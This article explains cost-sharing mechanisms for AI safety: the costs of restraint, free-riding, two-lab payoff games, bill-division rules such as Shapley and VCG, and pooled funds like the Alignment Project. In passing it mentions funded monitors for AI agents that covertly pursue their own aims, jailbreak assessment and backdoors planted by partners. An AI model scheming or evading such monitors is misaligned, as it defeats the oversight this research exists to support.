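# Cost-Sharing Mechanisms for AI Risk Mitigation

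## What restraint costs, and why nobody wants to pay first

A cost-sharing mechanism is a rule that determines which shared measure a group will provide and how much each participant pays. Neighbours who split the repair of a private road use one, and so do countries that run a joint research laboratory. In AI policy, the participants are the companies that build the most capable models (the labs) and the governments of the states where they work. They might share the cost of restraint, which means slowing, limiting or adding safeguards to AI development that a developer or state could otherwise pursue faster. Proposals range from a common fund for safety testing to payments between governments.

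These proposals respond to a standoff in which several labs want everyone to be more careful, but none wants to be careful alone. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised since 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It gave up that promise on 24 February 2026. Its main argument, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, was that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Then in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged all the labs to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed the call within hours, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg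 rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, summed up the labs' new stance as safety over growth, even at a cost. The February decision and the September appeal are more consistent than they seem, because how much a lab loses by holding back depends partly on whether its competitors hold back too.

### Five kinds of cost

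The plainest cost is direct spending on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists data collection and curation, system testing, research into social impact and, for some systems, technical work to guarantee reliability. Much of this takes compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute that a lab uses for safety research can't also be used to train a stronger model or serve customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds a model of the AI race on that constraint. In its illustrative example, a lab running at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. Salaries and chips have prices, so anyone willing to pay, including a rival, can cover this cost.

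The safety tax, also known as the alignment tax, is the extra money, computing power or time needed to make an AI system safer, or the performance lost in doing so. It overlaps with direct spending, but lost performance is different because the finished product does less. Askell and her co-authors gave the examples of a self-driving car with a speed limit and a company that declines to build a lucrative facial recognition system because it could undermine civil liberties. A payment can replace the lost revenue if somebody can estimate it, but the estimate depends on what rivals do. Customers may accept slow cars until one manufacturer sells a fast one.

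At that point the safety tax has turned into a positional cost, which is what a developer or state loses by falling behind a rival, as distinct from what it spends on safety. A company that arrives first can patent its methods, make it costly for users to switch, and buy up scarce hardware, data and talent. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers sometimes do better because they free-ride on the leader's research and know more about the market, which weakens the pressure to rush. Still, there is some evidence that falling behind changes behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who lagged showed a stronger tendency to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their rival's previous move. A game is very different from corporate decision-making, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow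 Down AI Research* points to a real case, Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. States also worry about falling behind. American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Positional cost depends more on what rivals do than any other item on the list. It mostly disappears if everyone slows equally, but it may exceed everything else on the list if one lab slows alone.

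Proving compliance is a further burden, but a lab that is careful in private gives its rivals no reason to follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for published risk reports and for outside reviewers who between them see every section. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wants independent auditors, and says that evaluations, monitoring and "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) take time and resources, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. Money covers the auditor's fee and the staff time, but it does less to address secrets leaking to a competitor in the process. Leaks are a worse problem between states, because the inspector may work for an adversary.

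Unlike the other costs, liability for harm falls when a lab is more cautious. It belongs with them because it determines how much of the possible damage a lab counts when deciding whether to accept the other costs. A company cannot pay out more than it has, and Askell and colleagues noted that if this limit caps the expected cost of a catastrophe, the firm may give too little weight to the most extreme risks. Victims or taxpayers bear the part of a damage award that the responsible firm cannot pay, which is called its residual liability. Insurance or a common pool can cover liability with money, and the amount due depends far more on the harm and the law than on who is ahead in the race.

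### Public goods and free-riding

Even the costs that money can cover tend to go unpaid, and economists have a standard explanation. A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using it. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are both public goods. Because people benefit whether or not they pay, each has a reason to free-ride, or let others pay. The group therefore usually buys less of the good than would be worthwhile for them all. The same problem arises in Gan's model, where each of three equal labs counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds but keeps the advantages of arriving sooner.

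*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, finds that AI safety is a global public good in some respects but not others. Safety knowledge fits the description well. A finding about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) is no less useful to one lab because another lab uses it. Such findings also tend to spread because the field is used to open preprints, even where patents slow them for a while. The same is largely true of testing frameworks and incident-response protocols. And when a catastrophe is prevented, no country can exclude another from the benefit.

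Unlike public goods, the inputs to risk mitigation (compute, research money and specialised staff) are rivalrous and excludable. A chip that one team is using, for example, is unavailable to the next. This helps with cost sharing, because a group can jointly buy things that have owners and prices.

A more awkward misfit is what Blomquist and colleagues call the safety-capability paradox. Better interpretability may help people both oversee a model and build a more powerful one, so a state can have strategic reasons to keep a safety advance to itself. They think some safety work, such as monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms, separates cleanly from capabilities work, while alignment research and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check) overlap with it. They also worry about accountability. If safety is everybody's responsibility,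 the few labs and states that create most of the risk may find it easier to wait for the others. A company that must pay for its own safety research and give away the results might do less of it.

Public goods also differ in how contributions add up. A new method for formally verifying software only has to be developed once, and then everyone can copy it, so it makes sense to fund the strongest team. Basic safeguards are needed at every developer, because one careless developer can endanger everybody. Money for safeguards therefore has to reach the weakest participant, who may well be the least inclined to take part.

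Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagrees, arguing that competition and liability already give each lab enough reason to act alone. Labs that neglect alignment will fall behind, he says, and labs whose models cause harm will face significant liability. He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent to strengthen its security, which did not depend on other labs doing the same first. Economic theory allows for this, since an actor whose own benefit exceeds the full cost of a public good will provide it without help, and the public will benefit too.

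That seems plausible for failures that hit a lab's own customers, but much less so for harms to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Competition can also push safety investment in either direction. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one language model provider selling to several competing firms. Those firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of the safety it supplies.

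### Two labs and one safety measure

In a simple example, two labs, A and B, can each adopt a safety measure at a cost of 6. Each adoption is worth 4 to each lab because it lowers a danger they both face. The total benefit is therefore 8, and the pair gains 2 after costs. The table gives the result for A, then for B, under two ways of paying.

| What the labs do | Each pays its own bill | They split every bill equally |
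|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A adopts | −2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Only B adopts | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |
| Both adopt | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the middle column, if B does not adopt, A gets −2 by adopting and 0 by holding off. If B does adopt, A gets 2 by adopting and 4 by holding off. Adopting leaves A worse off by 2 either way, and B faces the same choice, so neither adopts and both get 0, although each would get 2 if both adopted.

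If the two labs instead split the cost of every adoption, each adoption costs each lab 3 and brings it 4. Each lab then gains 1 by adopting, whatever its rival does, so both adopt. Splitting the cost changes who pays for the measure, but not its total cost or its usefulness.

The first of two tests for an arrangement like this is the participation condition, which requires that each party do at least as well inside an agreement as outside it. The labs get 0 each without an agreement and 2 each with joint adoption, so the condition holds. It would fail if one lab had to pay 9 of the joint bill of 12, because the protection is worth only 8 to that lab. It would also fail for a lab that expected its rival to adopt regardless, since staying out would then be worth 4, compared with 2 for joining.

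The compliance condition is the requirement that a party inside an agreement does at least as well by keeping it as by cheating. Suppose the labs merely promise each other to adopt, each at its own expense. Both would gladly sign, because 2 beats 0. But a lab that breaks its word while the other keeps it gets 4, so the promise passes the participation test and fails on compliance. With split bills, a lab that skips its own adoption still owes half of its rival's and ends up with 1, against 2 for keeping the agreement. (A lab that could also refuse to pay its half would be back at 4, so somebody has to be able to collect.)

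The split also works only if both labs can observe the spending. If B adopts the measure and A does not, but A still sends B an invoice for 6, A pays 3 towards B's measure, receives 3 for its own fictitious one, and gets protection worth 4. A ends up with 4 and B with −2, the same as without cost-sharing. Outright forgery may be rare, but safety and capability research overlap enough that labs can dispute what counts as a safety cost. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe capability work in the language of safety. Anthropic faces a related observation problem. Its policy commits it to match its competitors' safeguards, delaying development if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can contain catastrophic risk, but it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they can.

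Finally, the example assumes that neither lab loses business to the other. Under the split, a lab that adopts comes out only 1 ahead, so it will refuse again if adopting slows it down and its rival takes business worth more than 1 from it. A rule that splits only invoiced costs doesn't cover that loss.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all three then at OpenAI, described the general form of this game in 2019, well before the labs began calling for a joint slowdown. They wrote *a* for what a company gets when both develop responsibly, *b* for being responsible alone, *c* for cutting corners while the other is responsible, and *d* for when both cut corners. If a company puts the chance that its rival will cooperate at *p*, cooperating is rational when

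p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Each of their five factors shifts one term in this inequality:

- High trust: each company thinks it likely that the other will cooperate (a high *p*).
- Shared upside: both gain a lot from being responsible together (a high *a*).
- Low exposure: a company loses little if it turns out to be the only responsible one (a *b* that is not too bad).
- Low advantage: a company gains little by cutting corners while its rival does not (a low *c*).
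- Shared downside: both suffer if both cut corners (a low *d*).

In the two-lab example, when each lab pays its own bill, the left side of the inequality is 4p − 2 and the right side is 4p. The left side is always 2 lower, so trust doesn't help. Even a lab that is certain its rival will adopt gets 4 by not adopting and only 2 by adopting. When the labs split the bills, the left side is 1 + p and the right side is p, so cooperating is better at any level of trust. Splitting lowers exposure by raising *b* from −2 to 1 and lowers advantage by cutting *c* from 4 to 1, while *a* and *d* stay the same. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, made a related point when it listed cheaper safety precautions under low advantage.

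If a technology is dangerous enough, the shared downside can sometimes lead firms to hold back without any payment. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two firms that choose how fast to develop when a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that are tied at the edge of what is safe cannot sustain permanent joint pacing. A higher hazard, faster progress in safety and more patient firms all favour pacing.

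Askell and colleagues thought their one-shot game probably made matters look worse than they are, because companies that meet repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against cheats. They also acknowledged that real cooperation comes in degrees and that a company may not be able to tell whether another is keeping to an agreement. OpenAI's companion piece gave an example from electronics. Manufacturers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell their products in the European Union, so a firm that complied had little to fear there from competitors that kept using lead. The requirement protected the firm's position without any cost-sharing because it applied to every competitor in that market.

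## Rules for dividing a shared bill

An equal split suited the two labs in the earlier example because they were identical. Real labs differ in size, revenue and how much testing their models need, so several rules for dividing a bill between them are defensible. Economists developed most of these rules for shared facilities such as runways, water pipes and telephone networks.

Suppose three labs each need a secure facility for testing dangerous capabilities. Building its own would cost a small lab 30, a medium lab 60 and a large lab 90. A facility big enough for the large lab could also serve the other two, so a shared one would cost 90 in total, compared with 180 for three separate ones.

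Economists call this an airport problem, because a runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves the smaller ones. *Airport Problems* (2014) starts from the requirement that each user pay some of the cost, but no more than it would pay alone. This is a participation condition, where a user that doesn't join would build its own facility.

### Five division rules

Under equal shares, each of n labs pays C/n, where C is the total cost. Here, each lab pays 30. The large lab saves 60, since it would have paid 90 alone, while the small lab saves nothing. Any added burden of sharing, such as a risk of leaking secrets, would keep the small lab out.

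Proportional shares follow some measure of size. A lab of size b pays C × b / B, where B is the combined size of all the labs. If the measure is stand-alone cost, the shares are 15, 30 and 45, and every lab pays half of what it would pay alone. Revenue and compute can give quite different results, because neither necessarily matches a lab's need for the facility. Suppose the small lab's parent company earns half of the combined revenue, the medium lab 20 percent and the large lab 30 percent. The small lab would then owe 45 and prefer to build its own facility for 30. The other two would still share the facility that costs 90, so the three labs would spend 120 in total instead of 90.

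The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, charges each lab for the cost it adds. That depends on who is already there, so the rule takes an average over every order in which the labs could join:

share of lab i = average over all n! orders of [C(labs before i, plus i) − C(labs before i)]

The first lab to join pays for a facility that meets its own needs, and each later one pays for any enlargement it requires.

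| Order of joining | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium, large | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Small, large, medium | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Medium, small, large | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Medium, large, small | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Large, small, medium | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Large, medium, small | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 10 | 25 | 55 |

The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of labs, but Littlechild and Owen found a shortcut for airport problems in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973). *Combinatorial Cost Sharing*, by Dobzinski and Ovadia, describes the steps. All three labs split the first 30, the cost of serving the smallest lab, and pay 10 each. The medium and large labs split the next 30, and the large lab pays the last 30 alone. The totals are again 10, 25 and 55.

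Serial cost sharing works in a similar way for services that labs want in different amounts. Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, designed it for services that get more expensive per unit as total demand grows, as specialist testers' time might. If three labs want amounts q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ q₃, their bills are:

- x₁ = C(3q₁) / 3
- x₂ = x₁ + [C(q₁ + 2q₂) − C(3q₁)] / 2
- x₃ = x₂ + C(q₁ + q₂ + q₃) − C(q₁ + 2q₂)

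Suppose three labs want 1, 2 and 3 units, and the total cost is the square of the total demand, or 36. Under serial cost sharing, they pay 3, 11 and 22. If the largest user raises its demand to 4, its own bill rises to 35 and the others still pay 3 and 11. If the labs instead paid in proportion to their use, the same increase would raise the smallest user's bill from 6 to 7, even though its own demand had not changed.

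Unlike testers' time, a test facility can serve several labs at once. *Serial Cost-Sharing of Excludable Public Goods* (Moulin, 1994) adapts the serial rule to such cases, and for the three labs it gives the Shapley shares. The adapted rule requires that a lab can be kept out of any part of the facility it hasn't paid for. If labs cannot be excluded and unit costs do not fall as the facility grows, Moulin found that only one mechanism treats everyone alike, leaves nobody worse off for joining, and gives labs no way to gain from false reports, even coordinated ones. That mechanism provides the smallest amount any lab requests and splits the cost equally. The three labs would each pay 10 for the facility that costs 30, and the large lab would go without the testing it needs.

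Lindahl prices, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, are based on members' benefits instead of costs. The group buys a public good up to the point where the members' marginal benefits (what one more unit is worth to each) add up to the cost of that unit. Each member pays its marginal benefit at that point for every unit bought. For example, suppose a round of shared safety testing costs 12, and after ten rounds one more would be worth 2, 4 and 6 to the three labs. The labs therefore buy ten rounds and pay 20, 40 and 60.

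### Who stays out

A lab that cannot afford its own facility may do without one. Suppose access is worth 12 to the small lab, 40 to the medium lab and 70 to the large lab. None would build alone, but together they value the shared facility at 122, which is more than its cost of 90. An organiser quotes each lab its share, lets any lab that refuses leave, and quotes new shares to the rest until nobody else leaves.

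| Rule | First quotes (small, medium, large) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30, 30, 30 | The small lab refuses, then the medium lab refuses 45, then the large lab refuses 90. Nobody gets a facility. |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | 15, 30, 45 | The small lab refuses. The others pay 36 and 54. |
| Proportional to revenue (50:20:30) | 45, 18, 27 | The small lab refuses. The others pay 36 and 54. |
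| Shapley or serial | 10, 25, 55 | All three accept. |

With proportional shares, the small lab loses access even though admitting it would cost the others nothing. In AI safety this could be dangerous, because the lab that drops out of shared testing may be the one most likely to cause an accident. Equal shares are even worse, because the labs lose a project that would have left them 32 better off in total.

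The Shapley rule's success here depends on how much each lab values access. If the medium lab valued access at 20 instead of 40, it would refuse its share of 25. The organiser would then have to ask the small lab for 15 and the large lab for 75, and both would refuse, although the three labs' values still total 102.

### Why labs understate what safety is worth

An outsider can check a construction cost or a revenue figure much more easily than they can check what safety is worth to a lab. The lab itself may not know how much it would pay for a slightly lower chance of disaster. Even if it knows, it has a reason to lie whenever its bill depends on the answer.

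Suppose the organiser builds the facility if the reported values cover the cost, and divides the bill in proportion to the reports. If everyone is honest, the large lab pays about 52. If it claims a value of 40 instead of 70, the reports still total 92, so the organiser builds the facility and the large lab pays only 39. But if the medium lab also understates its value, claiming 30, the total falls to 82, which doesn't cover the cost, and the organiser doesn't build the facility.

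*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) analyses two people who pay for a public good in proportion to the marginal benefits they report. Even if neither tries to outwit the other, both understate their benefits and they settle on too little of the good. If one expects the other not to react, that person can shift more of the cost onto the other by understating even further. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) further develops the idea of pledges that take effect only if enough people sign. These pledges reduce the fear of paying alone, but somebody still has to decide how much to ask of each lab.

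### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves independently found a way to make honesty pay. Their approach, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each party according to how its presence affects everyone else. For the test facility, it goes like this:

1. Each lab reports what access is worth to it. Honest reports are 12, 40 and 70.
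2. The organiser picks the option with the highest total value after costs. Serving all three labs yields 122 − 90 = 32, which beats every alternative.
3. The organiser works out the best result without each lab in turn. Without the small lab it is 110 − 90 = 20. Without the medium lab, or without the large one, no facility is worth its cost, so the best result is 0.
4. Each lab pays its reported value minus the amount its presence adds to the total. The small lab pays 12 − 12 = 0, the medium lab 40 − 32 = 8 and the large lab 70 − 32 = 38.

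The large lab pays 38 because the others' reports cover only 52 of the 90. Any report above 38 gets it the same access at the same price, so it gains nothing by exaggerating or modestly understating. If it reported less than 38, it would lose a facility worth 70 to it. The same reasoning applies to the other labs, whatever their rivals report.

But the payments add up to only 46, so someone outside the group must cover the other 44. Dobzinski and Ovadia give a more extreme case in which every user values access at more than the entire cost. No single user's presence then changes the decision, so nobody pays anything. Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, showed that a better formula can't fix the shortfall. These are essentially the only possible charges if the mechanism must always serve the right users, make honesty the best policy, pay no subsidies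 to individual users and leave none of them worse off.

Clarke's own version avoids the deficit by assigning cost shares in advance. Suppose each lab must pay 30 if the facility goes ahead. After that payment, the facility is worth −18 to the small lab, 10 to the medium lab and 40 to the large lab. The total is 32, so the organiser builds it. Without the large lab, the total would be −8 and the facility would not be built, so the large lab pays an extra 8 for changing the outcome. Neither of the other labs changes the outcome, so they pay only their 30 each. The organiser collects 98 for a facility that costs 90.

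The extra 8 cannot simply go back to the labs. Tideman and Tullock (1976) explained in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* that the organiser must waste such money or give it to outsiders, because participants who expect a share of it would change their reports. They calculated that the waste would be trivial in a large electorate, but it can be larger with only three labs. Clarke's formula, which rests on simplifying assumptions, puts the excess at no more than 0.05 percent of the cost when there are more than ten participants and a 10 percent gap between the assigned prices and the prices that the others' reports imply. With three participants and a 50 percent gap, it gives about 6 percent.

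A bigger problem is that the small lab now pays 30 for something worth 12 to it. It would never agree to this voluntarily, so Clarke's version needs a government or another body that can compel payment. Tideman and Tullock pointed out that compensating the small lab for its loss would encourage it to claim a bigger one. Sinn (1986) adds in *Sufficient Conditions for a Vanishing Clarke Tax* that the charge ignores people's budgets and so could bankrupt them.

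Both versions are also vulnerable to collusion. In the voluntary version, if the medium lab reports 60 and the large lab 90, the medium lab's charge falls from 8 to 0 and the large lab's from 38 to 30, while the deficit grows from 44 to 60. Whoever covers the deficit pays for the labs' savings, or as Moulin and Shenker put it, "the banker is the sucker". This takes little coordination, because a lab that already has access can exaggerate at no cost to itself and may lower a partner's bill. Tideman and Tullock found a similar weakness in the version with fixed shares, where the gain to each member of a coalition grows with the square of the number of other members. A handful of frontier labs whose executives already talk to each other could arrange such a deal more easily than thousands of voters could.

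### Four goals that conflict

An ideal mechanism would be efficient (it always picks the option with the highest total value after costs), honest (nobody gains by lying), voluntary (nobody ends up worse off for joining) and balanced (payments exactly equal the cost). Moulin and Shenker cite a 1976 proof by Green, Kohlberg and Laffont that no mechanism, even a compulsory one, can always be both efficient and balanced if honesty must be each party's best policy whatever the others do.

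The other three goals are compatible if efficiency is negotiable. Moulin and Shenker studied services, such as the test facility, for which adding a user to a larger group never costs more than adding one to a smaller group. They proved that quoting Shapley shares and letting labs drop out is honest, voluntary and balanced, and also resists collusion. This method works because a lab's share never rises when another lab joins. Other division rules with this property also work, but the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case loss among them. By their formulas, the three labs could lose at most 40 through a bad decision under the Shapley rule, while the voluntary VCG mechanism could run a deficit of up to 60. The Shapley rule seems the better choice for labs with no outside sponsor.

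Efficiency and budget balance become compatible if honesty only has to be each party's best policy on average, given what it believes about the others, but some parties may then expect to lose by joining. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary mechanism guarantees the efficient result without an outside subsidy, unless it is clear from the start whether they should trade. A lab that offers to pay a rival to delay a model is in much the same position. The rival has a reason to exaggerate what the delay would cost it, and the lab has a reason to understate what the delay is worth to it, so a worthwhile deal can fall through.

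Agreement is even harder in large groups. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, examined yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's consent. They found that if valuations are private and independent of each other, the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. A treaty that a hundred states must all approve therefore looks much less promising than an agreement among three labs.

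These two results assume that the parties' valuations are statistically independent. That is doubtful for AI, because labs see much of the same evidence about danger. In theory, an organiser can exploit even a weak correlation by making each party's payment depend on how well its report fits the others' reports. But the payments may have to be very large, and the theory assumes that the parties don't mind the risk.

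### What to base AI contributions on

A real fund would probably base contributions on something it could observe, rather than asking labs what safety is worth to them. Each possible measure would encourage labs to change their behaviour.

| Basis | Ease of measurement | How to game it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Easy for a company that sells only AI, hard for a conglomerate | Bundle AI with other products or book sales elsewhere | Keeping models in-house or giving them away |
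| Training compute | Fairly easy with access to data centre records | Split training runs or move them to unreported sites | Smaller or more efficient training runs |
| Assessed risk | Hard, because experts disagree | Avoid tests that might find a danger | Real safeguards, if the assessor is good |
| Ability to pay | Fairly easy for states and listed companies | Put the lab in a subsidiary with few assets | Very little |

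Splitting the bill by revenue is the most familiar rule, but revenue is a poor measure of how much risk a company creates. A lab that uses its most powerful model only for its own research could owe nothing for that model, while a company selling a harmless translation tool would pay on every sale.

Training compute is a closer measure of the risk a safety fund is meant to reduce, because bigger training runs tend to produce more capable models. It doesn't capture improvements that come from better algorithms or from using more compute after training. It is also unclear whether compute used for safety research should count. Charging for it would discourage work the fund exists to support, but exempting it would give developers a reason to label other work as safety research.

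Dividing the bill by assessed risk gives labs the most useful incentive in principle, since better safeguards would reduce a lab's share. But the lab that looks hardest for dangerous capabilities is likely to find the most, and it would be perverse to charge it more than a rival that never looked. An assessor could avoid this by running the same tests on every lab and presuming that any lab that refuses them is high-risk.

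Dividing the bill by ability to pay does little to change what a lab does with its models, but it can keep poorer participants from dropping out, which matters most for basic safeguards.

Combining these bases is probably better than relying on one. A fund could set a basic fee by ability to pay, add a charge for training compute, and reduce the total for labs that do well in independent tests. As Tideman and Tullock warn, the basic fee should never depend on what a participant said in earlier rounds. If a lab's stated enthusiasm for safety this year raises its fee next year, the lab will learn to understate it.

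## Pooled funds for safety research and testing

Safety research is one of the easier costs to share, because a group only has to pay for a finding once. A pooled fund combines money from several backers and awards it to researchers through a common selection process. The backers may be AI companies, governments, charities or investors.

Suppose four labs each want to test whether their models could help someone make a dangerous virus, and designing a good test costs $500,000. Designing four separate tests would cost $2 million. If the labs split the cost of one test equally, each pays $125,000. Each lab still has to run the test on its own models and fix whatever problems it finds, so pooling saves money only on work that would be the same at every lab. Pooling also adds a risk, because a flaw in the shared test would mislead all four labs.

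Even if pooling research saves only part of a safety measure's cost, it can lead labs to adopt the measure. In the earlier two-lab example, the measure cost each lab 6 and each adoption was worth 4 to each lab, so neither adopted. Suppose now that half of the 6 pays for research that either lab could copy. Once a pool has funded the research, a lab can adopt for another 3 and get 4 in benefits, so both adopt. Each lab then gets 8 in benefits and pays 3 for its own adoption and 1.5 for its share of the research, for a net gain of 3.5. When the labs split the full cost of both adoptions, each gained only 2 because they paid for the same research twice. But a lab that let its rival pay for all the research would gain 5, so the pool still has a free-rider problem.

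### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, the larger of the two main funds, began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs it. By February 2026 new backers had brought the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total.

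The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and several charities and venture investors. Contributions are voluntary, and the backers have not announced a rule for dividing the cost like those in the previous section. The UK AI Security Institute's public list of backers does not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, although all of them can read whatever the researchers publish.

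AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of around £450,000. One grantee, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can understand. Another, a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, is studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, including what they should remember or forget.

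The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the selection process. Applicants first submit a short outline, which reviewers judge on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then spend about four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor from the institute. A separate panel carries out the final assessment without the sponsor. Individual funders may also score the applications by their own criteria before a selection board decides.

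Grantees normally receive their money monthly, after reporting on agreed milestones. This helps prevent invoices for work that nobody did, which could undermine the two labs' cost-sharing deal.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that grantees own any intellectual property they develop, while the Project gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Limits on publication depend on the project and the source of its money. For-profit companies may receive venture capital in exchange for equity, and their investors may want to keep commercial information private. Some of the results could therefore be less widely available than an ordinary academic paper.

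The fund's future is also uncertain. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Voluntary backers must decide whether to pay for each round, so researchers can't plan their careers around the fund.

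### The AI Safety Fund and other joint work

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. In October 2023 they and several philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund, which has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund has made two rounds of grants.

The second round gave more than $5 million to 11 organisations, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for scheming (an AI agent covertly pursuing its own aims), and the University of Illinois is testing agents for cybersecurity risks. The fund requested proposals in late 2024 and took about a year to announce the winners, which is a long time in a field where new models appear every few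 months. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

The fund has also paid for shared tests similar to the one in the four-lab example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity group SecureBio, which helps assess whether frontier models could enable malicious actors to do dangerous virology work. The fund supported tests for bacterial threats as well.

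Developers share some work without pooling money. In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a framework for assessing jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and invited public comments until 21 December. Its members also exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Passing on a warning about a new jailbreak takes little effort and can save another company from discovering the weakness through an attack. Companies mainly contribute staff time, and their main worry is revealing too much about their own weaknesses to a competitor.

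The two funds total about $46 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. OpenAI called the Alignment Project one of the largest dedicated efforts to fund independent alignment research. Although their grants cover several years, the two funds together equal only about 0.01 percent of this year's expected AI investment. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026) projects that this investment will exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, which implies more than $400 billion. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project equals at most a few hours of its revenue, which is tens of billions of dollars a year.

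### What rivals can safely share

Some safety research gives away secrets or helps a rival build a stronger model, so a pool is limited by more than money. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for states such as the US and China. It assesses four areas of research against four risks: joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor.

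| Area | Examples | Main concerns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much compute a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a site's security; a backdoor could let a partner fake compliance | Easier to share |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, common definitions of an AI incident | Participants may push standards that favour themselves | Easier to share |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, a joint computing cluster | The same tools can support capability research; partners may tamper with them | Harder to share |
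| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Methods for getting the most out of a model may leak, along with security secrets | Harder to share |

The verdicts are the researchers' own judgements, and they did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, which might justify taking a larger risk. Each area also has exceptions. Bucknall and colleagues think that sharing general testing software, such as AISI's Inspect, probably reveals little. They are more cautious about elicitation, which means finding out how well a model can perform when prompted skilfully. Telling a language model to "think step by step" began as an elicitation technique and greatly improved performance on many tasks, so a lab that shares such methods may also help the recipient get better performance from its own models.

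One of the Alignment Project's grants shows how hard it is to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which could help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a related change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, any developer could use the finding to build a more capable model for the same money.

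Sorting projects by how their results could be used might work better than sorting them by topic. A common format for incident reports helps every developer without making anyone's model faster, so a fund can publish it freely. The fund should review a new training method more closely before publishing it. For a test of dangerous biology skills, the fund might publish the scores but restrict the questions, since a detailed test could guide someone trying to develop a model with those skills.

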